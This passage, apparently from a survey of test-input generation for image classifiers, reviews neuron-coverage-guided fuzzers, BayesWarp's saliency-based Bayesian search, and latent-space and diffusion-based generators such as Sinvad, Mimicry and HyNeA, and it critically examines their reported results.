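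With 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three digit classifiers and at least 1,969 for each of three ImageNet classifiers. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a road picture but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The failure is obvious, and a real camera could easily record the darker picture.

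DLFuzz followed in 2018 and needs only one network. It changes the seed in small steps that raise the probabilities of rival classes relative to the seed's class, and also raise the outputs of selected neurons. It records a failure when the network's prediction for the changed input differs from its prediction for the seed. Both generators therefore have objectives with one term for finding failures and another for increasing coverage, but no term for staying close to the data.

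### Why a coverage goal tends to leave the data

Together, the 10,000 real digits in the MNIST test set activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested. Rewarding a generator for activating the remaining neurons pushes it towards pictures that differ in at least one respect from all of these digits. Some of those pictures may be rare but readable digits, though many more are likely to be noise, because there are far more ways to arrange 784 pixels into noise than into digits.

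Some later coverage measures reward this more directly. Neuron boundary coverage records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, then counts how many neurons a set of tests pushes below the minimum or above the maximum. Ordinary inputs rarely do this. In *DeepHunter* (2018), the seeds for one network reached 0.04% of these outer regions, and the generated tests reached 3.1%. In *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), the original test sets of four image collections covered 2% to 4% of the outer regions, while generated failures covered 15% to 41%.

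Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds, three times with its coverage term ($\lambda_2 = 1$) and three times without it ($\lambda_2 = 0$). The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. It also raised the average distance between a test and its seed, measured as the sum of pixel differences, by 7% to 30%, and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%.

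Pei and colleagues call this distance "diversity" and treat an increase in it as a benefit. They rightly point out that more disagreements may only be many copies of the same mistake. But distance from the seed does not measure how much the tests differ from each other, since two tests could both be far from the seed and almost identical. The same figures could equally be evidence that the coverage term moved the pictures further from real digits and found fewer failures.

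### Whether coverage tracks useful failures

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that evens out the activations within a layer, which makes more neurons active. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 pictures in total, for eight networks that classify digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They then checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better in three respects.

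| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the pictures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The last row is relevant to variety because some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage tends to push pictures towards those classes and repeat the same wrong answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with automatic scores designed for photographs, so they left MNIST out of that part.

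The paper describes its results as correlations and does not claim that neuron coverage is useless. An attack can change each pixel only so much, and any change that activates more neurons uses up some of that allowance. A coverage term could therefore reduce the attack's success rate even if coverage were a good sign of a thorough test set. The results are strong evidence against using coverage as a goal for the search, but weaker evidence about using it to compare existing test sets.

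Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by comparing only tests that fail. They repeated and extended an earlier study, using four image collections. They used a generator to alter training pictures, then sorted the misclassified results by whether they activated new neurons. They retrained networks on one group or the other and compared them on 11 measures of robustness. No difference was statistically significant, with $p$-values between 0.079 and 0.487. A few are low enough that a larger experiment might find a small difference, but there is no sign of a large one.

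Yang and colleagues also found that two gradient attacks caused misclassifications significantly more often than coverage-guided generation did. This fits a suspicion raised in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the failures credited to high coverage came from the adversarial part of the search.

However, the coverage-guided tests were not redundant, because networks retrained on the gradient attacks did worse than before on the coverage-guided failures. Limiting the coverage-guided generator to changes in brightness, contrast and individual pixels made no significant difference, so its ability to rotate and blur pictures, which the attacks cannot do, does not seem to explain the result. The two kinds of search seem to find different weaknesses, so a tester who replaces one with the other may miss some failures.

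Coverage does reflect some real differences between inputs. In one digit classifier, Pei and colleagues found that two pictures of the same digit each activated roughly 84 neurons and had about 74 of them in common, while pictures of different digits had about 46 in common. A test set that leaves out a whole class would probably have lower coverage. Coverage is much less useful for comparing two test sets that both contain every class, which is the more common situation.

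Refining the measure has not solved the problem. Neural Coverage, a criterion from 2023, drops the activation threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron the outputs $+10$ and $-10$, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs $+5$ and $-5$ reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still contains the first two tests. Neural Coverage avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They also object to the original evaluation's assumption that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage.

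Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures as guides for the same generator. The generator applies effects such as fog, rain, blur and brightness changes to whole images, and keeps an altered image for further changes if it raises the chosen measure. They tested each measure with three rules for choosing the next seed on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations.

The choice of coverage measure made little difference to the outcome. Whichever measure guided the search, the others usually reached similar values, and retraining on the failures helped by similar amounts. Accuracy on failures held back from retraining rose from 2.8% to 80.4% on average. These sets contained only pictures the network had misclassified, so accuracy had to start near zero and the gain is less impressive than it looks. Average running time differed much more, from about two hours for the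 fastest measure to more than two days for the slowest.

The rule for choosing seeds mattered more. The simplest rule, taken from an earlier tool called TensorFuzz, favours recently changed pictures, and only 7% of the available seeds led to a failure. A rule that limits how often the generator may return to any one seed raised this to 78%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, retraining on failures from the limiting rule improved accuracy on held-back failures by 60 percentage points more than retraining on failures from the TensorFuzz rule. Retraining on the TensorFuzz failures also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures by 43 points, while retraining on the others raised it by 3. It makes sense that the choice of seeds matters for any method that alters existing inputs, because each test stays fairly close to its seed, so much of the variety in the tests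 has to come from the seeds.

All 84 configurations used a coverage goal, so the study cannot show whether coverage guidance helps. Vekariya and colleagues also set no limit on how far a picture could differ from its seed, arguing that limits would exclude realistic fog or glare. That is a fair reason, but heavy fog can also hide the object, and the failure counts don't separate readable pictures from unreadable ones.

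### How BayesWarp chooses what to change

BayesWarp is the generator that did better than AutoAttack on a tester's measures in the earlier comparison. Duan and colleagues designed it to change only the parts of a picture that matter most to the prediction and to target one wrong class after another, without trying to increase coverage.

BayesWarp begins with a saliency map, which scores each pixel's influence on the prediction. Three versions of BayesWarp each compute the map differently. The results below are for the version that uses SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture. BayesWarp keeps the top 10% of pixels, groups neighbouring ones together, discards very small groups and draws a box around each of the others. It merges boxes that overlap substantially or whose centres are less than six pixels apart. Then it selects boxes in order of total saliency,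 up to 60% of the picture. All planned changes take place inside the selected boxes.

BayesWarp lays a coarse grid over the selected region and chooses how much to brighten or darken each cell, because changing every pixel separately would still leave too many possibilities. It smooths these amounts across the pixels to avoid hard edges. The grid has 4 by 4 cells for ImageNet, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10 and a single cell for MNIST, so the planned change to a digit can only make the whole region lighter or darker.

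Let $P_o(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the original class, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it gives to the wrong class BayesWarp is currently aiming for. The search tries to increase

$$f(x) = \lambda(x)\,P_t(x) - \big(1-\lambda(x)\big)\,P_o(x), \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{P_t(x)}{P_t(x)+P_o(x)}$$

Duan and colleagues explain the weight $\lambda$ as a gradual shift, from suppressing the original class early in the search to promoting the target class later. But substituting the weight into the formula gives

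$$f(x) = \frac{P_t(x)^2 - P_o(x)^2}{P_t(x)+P_o(x)} = P_t(x) - P_o(x)$$

so the weight cancels out. The objective is simply the gap between the two probabilities, and a given change in either one counts equally throughout the search. This does not make it a bad objective, but the adaptive weighting cannot be a reason for BayesWarp's results.

BayesWarp first targets the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability on the unaltered seed. It makes a fixed number of changes aimed at that class, continuing after the first failure to collect more. Then it returns to the unaltered seed and targets the next most probable class. It can make up to 10,000 changes per seed. If BayesWarp divides them evenly, each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 gets about 1,100, and each of the 999 in ImageNet gets about ten.

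For each target, BayesWarp uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding high values of a function without evaluating it too many times. It fits a statistical model, here a sparse Gaussian process, to the changes tried so far and their scores. For any new set of grid values $u$, the model predicts a score $\mu(u)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(u)$, which tends to be larger where the search has tried little. BayesWarp draws 32 random candidate steps, ranks them by the upper-confidence rule

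$$a(u) = \mu(u) + \kappa\,\sigma(u)$$

with $\kappa = 1$, and runs the network only on the best one. For example, suppose one candidate has a predicted score of $-0.30$ and an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has $-0.40$ and 0.20. The rule gives them $-0.25$ and $-0.20$, so BayesWarp tries the second, even though its predicted score is lower. This makes the search less likely to keep refining the first promising change it finds. If a step hardly improves the score, BayesWarp adds a little random noise to the picture.

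### What BayesWarp found

Duan and colleagues used 100 correctly classified training images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as seeds, and tested two networks on each dataset. They repeated every experiment five times. The table compares BayesWarp with the earlier generator that found the most failures on each network, with failure counts rounded to the nearest ten.

| Network | Best earlier generator | Its failures | BayesWarp's failures | Its neuron coverage | BayesWarp's neuron coverage |
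|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | ADAPT | 1,820 | 3,190 | 74.6% | 59.8% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | SUNTest | 1,650 | 3,830 | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | NSGen | 4,120 | 4,750 | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | NSGen | 4,090 | 5,260 | 67.8% | 54.8% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | NSGen | 4,630 | 5,750 | 55.4% | 41.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NSGen | 4,390 | 5,600 | 40.8% | 29.7% |

On all six networks, BayesWarp found more failures but had neuron coverage 11 to 15 percentage points lower. This is further evidence that coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a test set will find. BayesWarp did score higher on two narrower measures, including one that counts only neurons with a large effect on the prediction. Duan and colleagues warn that this measure is related to the gradients behind their saliency maps, so it may favour their method.

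The advantage in failures is much larger on MNIST than on the photographs, where it is 15% to 29%. But BayesWarp made fewer than half of the MNIST seeds fail, compared with every seed in the other two collections. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because a digit has fewer classes it could plausibly be mistaken for. The single-cell grid might be another reason, since there are few ways to make a 5 fail by lightening or darkening one region.

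In most cases, BayesWarp's failures also covered more wrong labels than those of the earlier generators. They covered 5 or 6 wrong labels on MNIST, just over 8 on CIFAR-10, and 799 and 763 on the two ImageNet networks, though a wrong label is not the same as a failure mode.

To measure closeness to the data, Duan and colleagues use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), as in their comparison with AutoAttack. Its pretrained network, Inception-V3, converts each picture into a list of features. For the original pictures and for the generated tests, one then computes the mean of the features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. The distance between the two sets is

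$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID can miss differences between the tests and the real pictures even when there is only one feature. Suppose that feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real pictures, with most values near 0. If half of the tests have the value $-1$ and half have $+1$, their mean and standard deviation are also 0 and 1. The FID is zero, although none of the tests resembles the most common real pictures. FID also describes a whole set, so a few ruined pictures among thousands barely affect it. A set of near-copies of one good picture scores badly because it varies too little.

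BayesWarp's FID ranged from 52.8 to 89.5 across the six networks and was lower than that of the earlier generators in every comparison. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for the unaltered seeds. Even those would not score zero against a full collection, because 100 pictures cannot match all of its variety. Duan and colleagues treat the MNIST figures as useful only for comparing generators, since Inception-V3 was trained on photographs.

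Each test was also compared with its seed using CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. CLIP represents each picture as a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the pictures' similarity, with 1 meaning that the vectors point the same way. For BayesWarp, 71.3% of the failures had a similarity of at least 0.8, and 7.3% fell below 0.6. The share with a similarity of at least 0.8 was 57.7% for NSGen, 38.1% for SUNTest and 32.4% for ADAPT.

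### How far the comparison can be trusted

BayesWarp uses a prediction-inconsistency oracle, and nobody checked how many of its failures had kept their seed's label. The similarity scores suggest that many did but do not establish it, because a network trained on captioned photographs may rate a white 5 and a white 6 on black backgrounds as very similar. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that on large datasets the oracle may flag confusions between closely related classes, which are less serious than mistaking a dog for a truck.

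Retraining gives some indirect evidence that the altered pictures still match their seeds' labels. Adding 1,000 of BayesWarp's failures, with those labels, to each network's training data raised test accuracy by 0.44 percentage points for LeNet-5 and 0.74 for ResNet50. Many wrong labels would probably have lowered accuracy. But the gains are small, and a minority of mislabelled pictures could easily go unnoticed.

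The size of the failure counts is also hard to judge because the paper does not make clear whether they are averages per seed or totals for all 100 seeds. On ResNet18, 5,264.6 failures would be about half of all changes if the count is an average per seed, but about 0.5% if it is a total. The generators can still be compared with each other if all the counts use the same convention.

In that comparison, Duan and colleagues ran each earlier generator only on datasets from its own paper, because some of the generators depend on settings made for particular networks. They therefore did not test ADAPT on CIFAR-10, SUNTest on ImageNet or NSGen on MNIST. This is fair to the older tools, which might have done worse on unfamiliar networks, but it left BayesWarp with only two rivals on each dataset. The similarity percentages also average over different images for each generator, so part of the gap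 between 71.3% and 57.7% could come from the datasets.

Even if every failure were at the very top of its band, the average similarity for BayesWarp would be about 0.93. Another table in the paper gives 0.92 or 0.93 for each network. For these values to be averages, nearly all the failures would have to be at the top of their bands, so the values are perhaps medians.

Duan and colleagues also tested reduced versions of BayesWarp to see what each part contributes. One version replaced the Bayesian search with random changes inside the same region. It found 5.0% as many failures as the full method on all six networks, for example 159.5 against 3,190.4 on LeNet-4 and 263.2 against 5,264.6 on ResNet18. Independent runs on six networks and three image collections would normally give six different ratios, and Duan and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. Until someone repeats the experiment,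 this result is weak evidence of how much the Bayesian search adds.

### When a constraint helps the search

The other reduced version allowed changes anywhere in the picture, not only in salient regions. On ResNet18, the number of failures fell from 5,264.6 to 3,106.1 and the number of different wrong labels fell from 8.3 to 7.4, while the FID rose from 67.3 to 139.8. The other five networks showed the same pattern, with 40% to 53% fewer failures and an FID at least twice as high.

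These figures also call for some caution because, on ResNet18 and ResNet50, the reduced version's failure count equals the full count multiplied by the share of seeds that still failed (0.59 and 0.52), to one decimal place. That could happen if those seeds produced exactly as many failures as before, but such a precise match is surprising. A separate experiment on ResNet18 still points to the same conclusion. When Duan and colleagues raised the limit on the region's size from 60% to 80% of the picture, the FID rose but the number of wrong labels did not.

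If the result holds, the search that changed only one region of the picture stayed closer to the data and also found more failures. This is possible when the number of tests is limited. If a share $r$ of the changes inside the region cause failures, random search there finds about $nr$ failures in $n$ tests. If a share $w$ of the changes to the whole picture cause failures, random search over the whole picture finds about $nw$, so the constraint helps whenever $r$ is greater than $w$. With unlimited tests and separate control over every pixel, a search over the whole picture would find every failure that a search over the region can find.

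Two features of BayesWarp make this likely. First, its saliency map selects the pixels that most influence the prediction, so changes elsewhere mostly alter the background, which adds to the distance without adding many failures. Second, its grid is coarse. BayesWarp chooses four amounts of change for a CIFAR-10 picture whether the grid covers the selected region or the whole picture. When the grid covers the whole picture, each cell takes up about a quarter of it, so the search can no longer darken one part of an object and leave the rest alone.

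The limit on brightness in the earlier example had the opposite effect, because it excluded one of the two failure regions entirely. BayesWarp's restriction could also exclude failures, because a saliency map marks what the network currently relies on. If a driving network steers by the lane markings and ignores standing water, the map will mostly mark the lane markings, and the search will leave most of the road surface unchanged.

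## Generating inputs with a learned model of the data

Making a dry road look flooded in an image requires changing thousands of pixels together, and a search over single pixels or small regions will almost never find such a change. A generative model has learned which pixel values tend to occur together. If the search changes the model's latent coordinates and the model generates the pixels from them, changing a few numbers can alter the shape of a digit or the pose of an animal.

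### How a move in latent space becomes a test

With a VAE that has encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the search adds a change $\delta$ to the latent coordinates of the seed $x$ and decodes the result:

$$x' = D\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

The tester then runs the network on $x'$. The decoder's outputs share the low-level features of its training pictures. A decoder trained on MNIST draws pale strokes on a black background for almost any input the search gives it, whereas random pixel values look like static.

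An input generated from a VAE's latent space can look realistic and still lose its original label. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared two ways of blending one picture into another. Averaging the pixels gives an unnatural mix, like a double exposure. Averaging the latent coordinates, $D\big((1-t)E(x_0) + tE(x_1)\big)$ with $t$ rising from 0 to 1, gives a fairly plausible picture at most steps. But if $x_0$ is a 5 and $x_1$ is a 6, the picture must stop being a 5 somewhere along the way. The decoded strokes are equally clean on both sides of that point, and a VAE trained without labels has no information about where it is.

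### Sinvad's search for the nearest changed prediction

Sinvad, the generator that Kang and colleagues built, starts from a test picture $x$ and makes a population of candidates by adding random noise to its latent coordinates. It decodes each candidate into a picture $x'$ and gives it a score, where lower is better:

$$f(x') = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the prediction is the same as for } x \\ \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

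Sinvad keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, joins the first part of one candidate's list of coordinates to the last part of another's, adds a little more noise and repeats. For MNIST, the list has 400 coordinates and the initial noise in each has standard deviation 1, so the first candidates are typically about $\sqrt{400} = 20$ units from the seed. Many may look quite unlike the seed, and the search then moves back toward the closest picture on which the prediction still differs.

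That picture lies just across the network's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one prediction and inputs that get another. Kang and colleagues show an example that could be a 4 or a 9. Such ambiguity is expected with an accurate network, because its prediction probably changes close to where people's judgments change. It also fits the human ratings, in which many of Sinvad's readable digits no longer matched their labels.

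Ambiguous pictures are poor evidence of individual failures, but the search can still show which classes a network is likely to confuse. Kang and colleagues gave Sinvad a target class and recorded how often it found a picture that the network put in that class. They then trained a series of networks, swapping more of the training labels between 0 and 1 each time. Sinvad's success rate for this pair rose steadily as they swapped more labels, but the error rate on the ordinary test set hardly changed until they had swapped a large share. The success rate can therefore reveal a training fault even if nobody can label each picture with confidence.

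### Mimicry's mixing of two classes

Sinvad adds random noise to a single list of coordinates. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to give more control. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes pictures from random numbers, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's pictures are hard to distinguish from the data. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent coordinates are divided into layers. In one version, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

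Mimicry makes a picture of the class under test and checks that the network recognises it. It then looks up the network's second most probable class for that picture and draws latent coordinates for an example of that class. It mixes the two sets layer by layer,

$$w'_i = \kappa_i\, w_{0,i} + (1-\kappa_i)\, w_{g,i}$$

where $w_{0,i}$ is layer $i$ of the original, $w_{g,i}$ is the same layer of the target, and $\kappa_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1. A blue car could in this way take the outline of a truck but keep its paint. An optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities $p_0$ and $p_g$ of the two classes together, by minimising

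$$\frac{|p_0 - p_g|}{p_0 + p_g}$$

Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 score 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 score 0.02. A second objective favours weights unlike those already tried.

Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad on five image sets, allowing 15,000 predictions per test. On their ten ImageNet classes, the original class fell outside the network's top two in 59% of Sinvad's tests and 7% of Mimicry's. About 20 people per image set then said which classes they could recognise in ten pictures from each generator.

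| Image set | Mimicry: any class | Mimicry: original class | Mimicry: target class | Sinvad: any class | Sinvad: original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 46% | 42% | 79% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 42% | 28% | 76% | 27% |
| SVHN | 87% | 24% | 33% | 67% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 47% | 9% | 59% | 26% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71% | 19% | 6% | 71% | 24% |

On MNIST, people were split between the two digits almost as evenly as the network. Calling such a picture a failure would therefore be close to arbitrary, although the split does suggest that the network's boundary is in a sensible place. On ImageNet, people saw some class in 71% of Mimicry's pictures but one of the two intended classes in only 25%. Five of the ten classes are sharks and rays, which many people cannot tell apart, and this may explain part of the gap. Sinvad kept the ImageNet label slightly more often,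 probably because it mostly blurred the seed and left the object where it was.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) criticizes Mimicry for altering the whole latent vector, which mixes features that matter to the prediction with features that don't. The paper's generator, Detect, changes one feature at a time, so a tester can see which change altered the prediction.

### Attaching the generator to the tested network

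A generator can also restrict tools that were never designed to respect the data. A falsifier searches for an input that violates a stated property of a network, and a verifier tries to prove that no such input exists. Without a restriction, both consider every possible list of pixel values. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, attach a generator $G$ to the front of the tested network $N$ and treat the pair as one larger network, $N(G(z))$. The property to check becomes

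$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d:\ \phi\big(N(G(z))\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of latent coordinates, $c$ is a limit on each of them and $\phi$ is the condition that the output must meet. Existing tools need no modification, because they simply receive a longer network with a different input.

Toledo and colleagues tested a small classifier of clothing pictures against 20 properties, for example that whenever it predicts "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". They ran four falsifiers and three verifiers, five times per property. Without a generator, the falsifiers' violations looked like random noise. With a VAE as the generator, most looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals. The most successful falsifier found 71 violations with the generator and 85 without it. With the generator, the median similarity between a violation and its reconstruction by a larger VAE rose from under 0.1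 to over 0.6. However, many generated pictures scored higher than the median real test picture, probably because smooth pictures are easier to reconstruct.

One verifier also produced 25 proofs, whereas none of the three had proved anything about the original network. Each of the 20 properties was run five times, so these may be the same five properties proved in every run. To keep the problem small enough for the verifiers, Toledo and colleagues used a VAE with only two latent coordinates. All the images it can generate lie on a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space, and almost no real photograph of a shoe falls exactly on that surface. The proofs therefore hold for generated images but do not strictly cover even the images in the training set.

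A larger generator would cover more, but the effect of the limit $c$ would be less obvious. Limits of three standard deviations include $0.9973^2$, or 99.5%, of the latent distribution with two coordinates, but only $0.9973^{512}$, or about 25%, with 512. Five standard deviations would bring the share back above 99.9%, but the region to search or verify would be much larger.

The verifiers could not handle DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images, so Toledo and colleagues tested it only with a falsifier. The falsifier found violations of all ten properties when it could use any pixels, six with a VAE attached, and only two with a GAN attached. Since the network was the same each time, at least some of the missing violations must be due to which images each generator could produce, or how easily the falsifier could search them.

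### Starting from a written requirement

All these methods still leave the tester to decide whether a prediction was right. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) get the oracle from a written requirement of the form "if this condition holds, then the network shall do that". One of their driving requirements is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. They based it on a Virginia traffic law but made the condition narrower than the law's and the required behaviour more lenient, so that any violation of the requirement would also break the law.

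A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Mozumder and colleagues start with Flux, a large diffusion model that generates pictures from text. Prompting it with only a requirement's condition gave plausible street scenes, but the camera height varied and some cars drove the wrong way. They then labelled the training pictures with terms such as "within 10 metres" and adjusted Flux on those that met the condition by training a small set of added parameters. Each requirement gets its own adjusted generator. The program generates as many new pictures as the tester wants and checks the network's output against the second half of the requirement. The method doesn't start from a seed picture, so there is no seed label that a change could make wrong, but a generated picture may not show what the condition describes.

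Mozumder and colleagues tried this on 19 requirements for digits, faces and simulated driving. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the pictures met their conditions, and the tests exposed failures for 17 of the requirements. The researchers then looked at 30 failing pictures for each of the ten cases with the most failures. Most of these pictures were valid, but all 30 were invalid for the requirement that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The generator had drawn a vehicle within that distance in every picture, so the network was right not to accelerate. Since none of the 30 was a real failure, probably at most about one in ten of the remaining failures for this requirement is real.

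The published false positive rate for this requirement is 11.3%, which sounds tolerable. But it is a share of all tests, calculated as

$$(1 - m)(1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the share of tests that the network passed and $m$ is the share of inspected failures that met the condition. Here $m$ is zero, so the 11.3% is the entire failure rate. Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator could not learn the distance from pictures in which other cars were 16 to 25 metres ahead. After they removed those pictures and adjusted Flux again, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that picture did not meet the condition either.

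A failure can also expose a badly written requirement. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red light, but in the failing pictures the light was far down the road, so Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to the requirement. In a further study, three ImageNet classifiers shared many failures on pictures of insects, often because the insect sat on a large flower and the classifiers named the flower instead.

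### How the three types of model compare

Different generators are usually paired with different search methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on each of five tasks, for 15 generators in total. The search tries to reduce the difference between the expected class's probability and the highest probability of any other class, and stops when the expected class is no longer the most probable. It creates 25 images per round, for up to 250 rounds per seed. The team started with 100 seeds per generator and discarded those the network already misclassified.

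They ran everything twice, once with an initial change to the latent coordinates of 1/10,000 of each model's latent range and once with 1/1,000. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the smaller change and the second is for the larger. Two people from a pool of 364 assessors judged each failing picture, and a picture counts as valid only if both judged it valid.

| Task | Model | Failures found | Valid failures | Valid, with label kept | Time per picture (ms) |
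|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 4, 99 | 2, 73 | 2, 36 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | GAN | 8, 96 | 6, 67 | 5, 42 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 44, 87 | 20, 35 | 6, 12 | 961 |
| SVHN | VAE | 33, 66 | 17, 26 | 7, 8 | 4.1 |
| SVHN | GAN | 36, 83 | 11, 30 | 5, 15 | 1.8 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 66, 95 | 26, 22 | 15, 4 | 1,213 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32, 39 | 17, 12 | 5, 4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46, 69 | 21, 22 | 4, 5 | 1.7 |
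| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 78, 87 | 47, 54 | 29, 37 | 1,903 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14, 14 | 11, 14 | 9, 9 | 12 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85, 85 | 63, 71 | 23, 23 | 21 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 86, 87 | 79, 82 | 39, 46 | 1,946 |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25, 25 | 23, 20 | 21, 15 | 12 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 87, 99 | 77, 86 | 36, 44 | 21 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 71, 73 | 70, 73 | 65, 63 | 1,946 |

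Across all 15 generators, the larger change produced 1,104 failures, and people confirmed 363 of them (33%) as valid pictures that kept their label. The smaller change produced 715 failures, and people confirmed 271 (38%). A raw count from this kind of search is therefore about three times the number of usable failures.

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, which is 32 more labels, or about seven times as many. The GAN was ahead on the digit tasks with the larger change. The VAE struggled with photographs from the start. The network recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas, so the VAE's high rates of label preservation on ImageNet are based on those few seeds.

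The models in this comparison differed in training data as well as type. The VAEs and GANs learned only from each task's own training data, while the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, had already learned from a vast collection of other images. Some of its advantage on photographs probably comes from that collection.

The diffusion model is also far slower. For MNIST with the larger change, the VAE needed 63 rounds on average, or about 1,600 pictures, which take under half a second to generate. The diffusion model needed only 27 rounds, but its roughly 670 pictures take nearly 11 minutes. For pizza, the GAN takes about 25 seconds per seed and the diffusion model about 10 minutes.

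Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes harm validity or label preservation across the models. This is a fair summary of the average, but the share of valid failures fell with larger changes for eight of the 15 generators. For the diffusion model on SVHN, the number of confirmed failures fell from 15 to 4, even though it found more failures in total. The two settings may also differ less than they appear to, because the search doubles the size of the change whenever a round brings no improvement. After four such rounds, the smaller change has passed the larger one's starting value. Other methods limit the change directly. LATTE caps its steps, and latent truncation keeps the coordinates near the centre.

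### Diffusion models on larger tasks

Diffusion models are slow, which matters most when a search has to try thousands of pictures. HyNeA, the generator in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, follows gradients instead. It generates a starting picture from noise and checks that the tested network recognises it. Then, separately for each test, it adjusts a small network attached to the diffusion model to lower the sum of the pixel distance from the starting picture and the tested network's error, measured against a chosen wrong answer.

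For one ImageNet classifier, HyNeA needed 25 predictions per test on average, against about 2,500 for Mimicry and 700 for the older diffusion generator from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. The difference in time was smaller, at 94 seconds against 109 for Mimicry and 206 for the older generator, because each of HyNeA's gradients has to pass back through the whole diffusion process. People found the original label in 79% of HyNeA's pictures, 46% of the older generator's and 29% of Mimicry's. This ranking is plausible, but only 20 people took part, and they saw 20 pictures from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and only four from the older generator. The experiment also replaced Mimicry's usual objectives with HyNeA's.

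The safety-critical test used YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in road scenes. HyNeA changed all of the five most confident detections in every scene, while the older diffusion generator changed 72% of them. The street scenes in the example pictures stay largely intact, but no people judged the driving pictures, so it is unclear how often the target object was still there. If the generator had removed a car, the detector would have been right not to report one.

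HyNeA also lacks part of the safeguard built into Toledo and colleagues' method, which moves the latent coordinates of a fixed generator and so can only produce pictures that the generator could already make. HyNeA adjusts an attached network, which changes what the generator can make. Whether the pictures stay close to the data then depends on the pixel term and on keeping the adjustments small. When the researchers used larger adjustments, the pictures visibly deteriorated.

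### What lies outside the generator's reach

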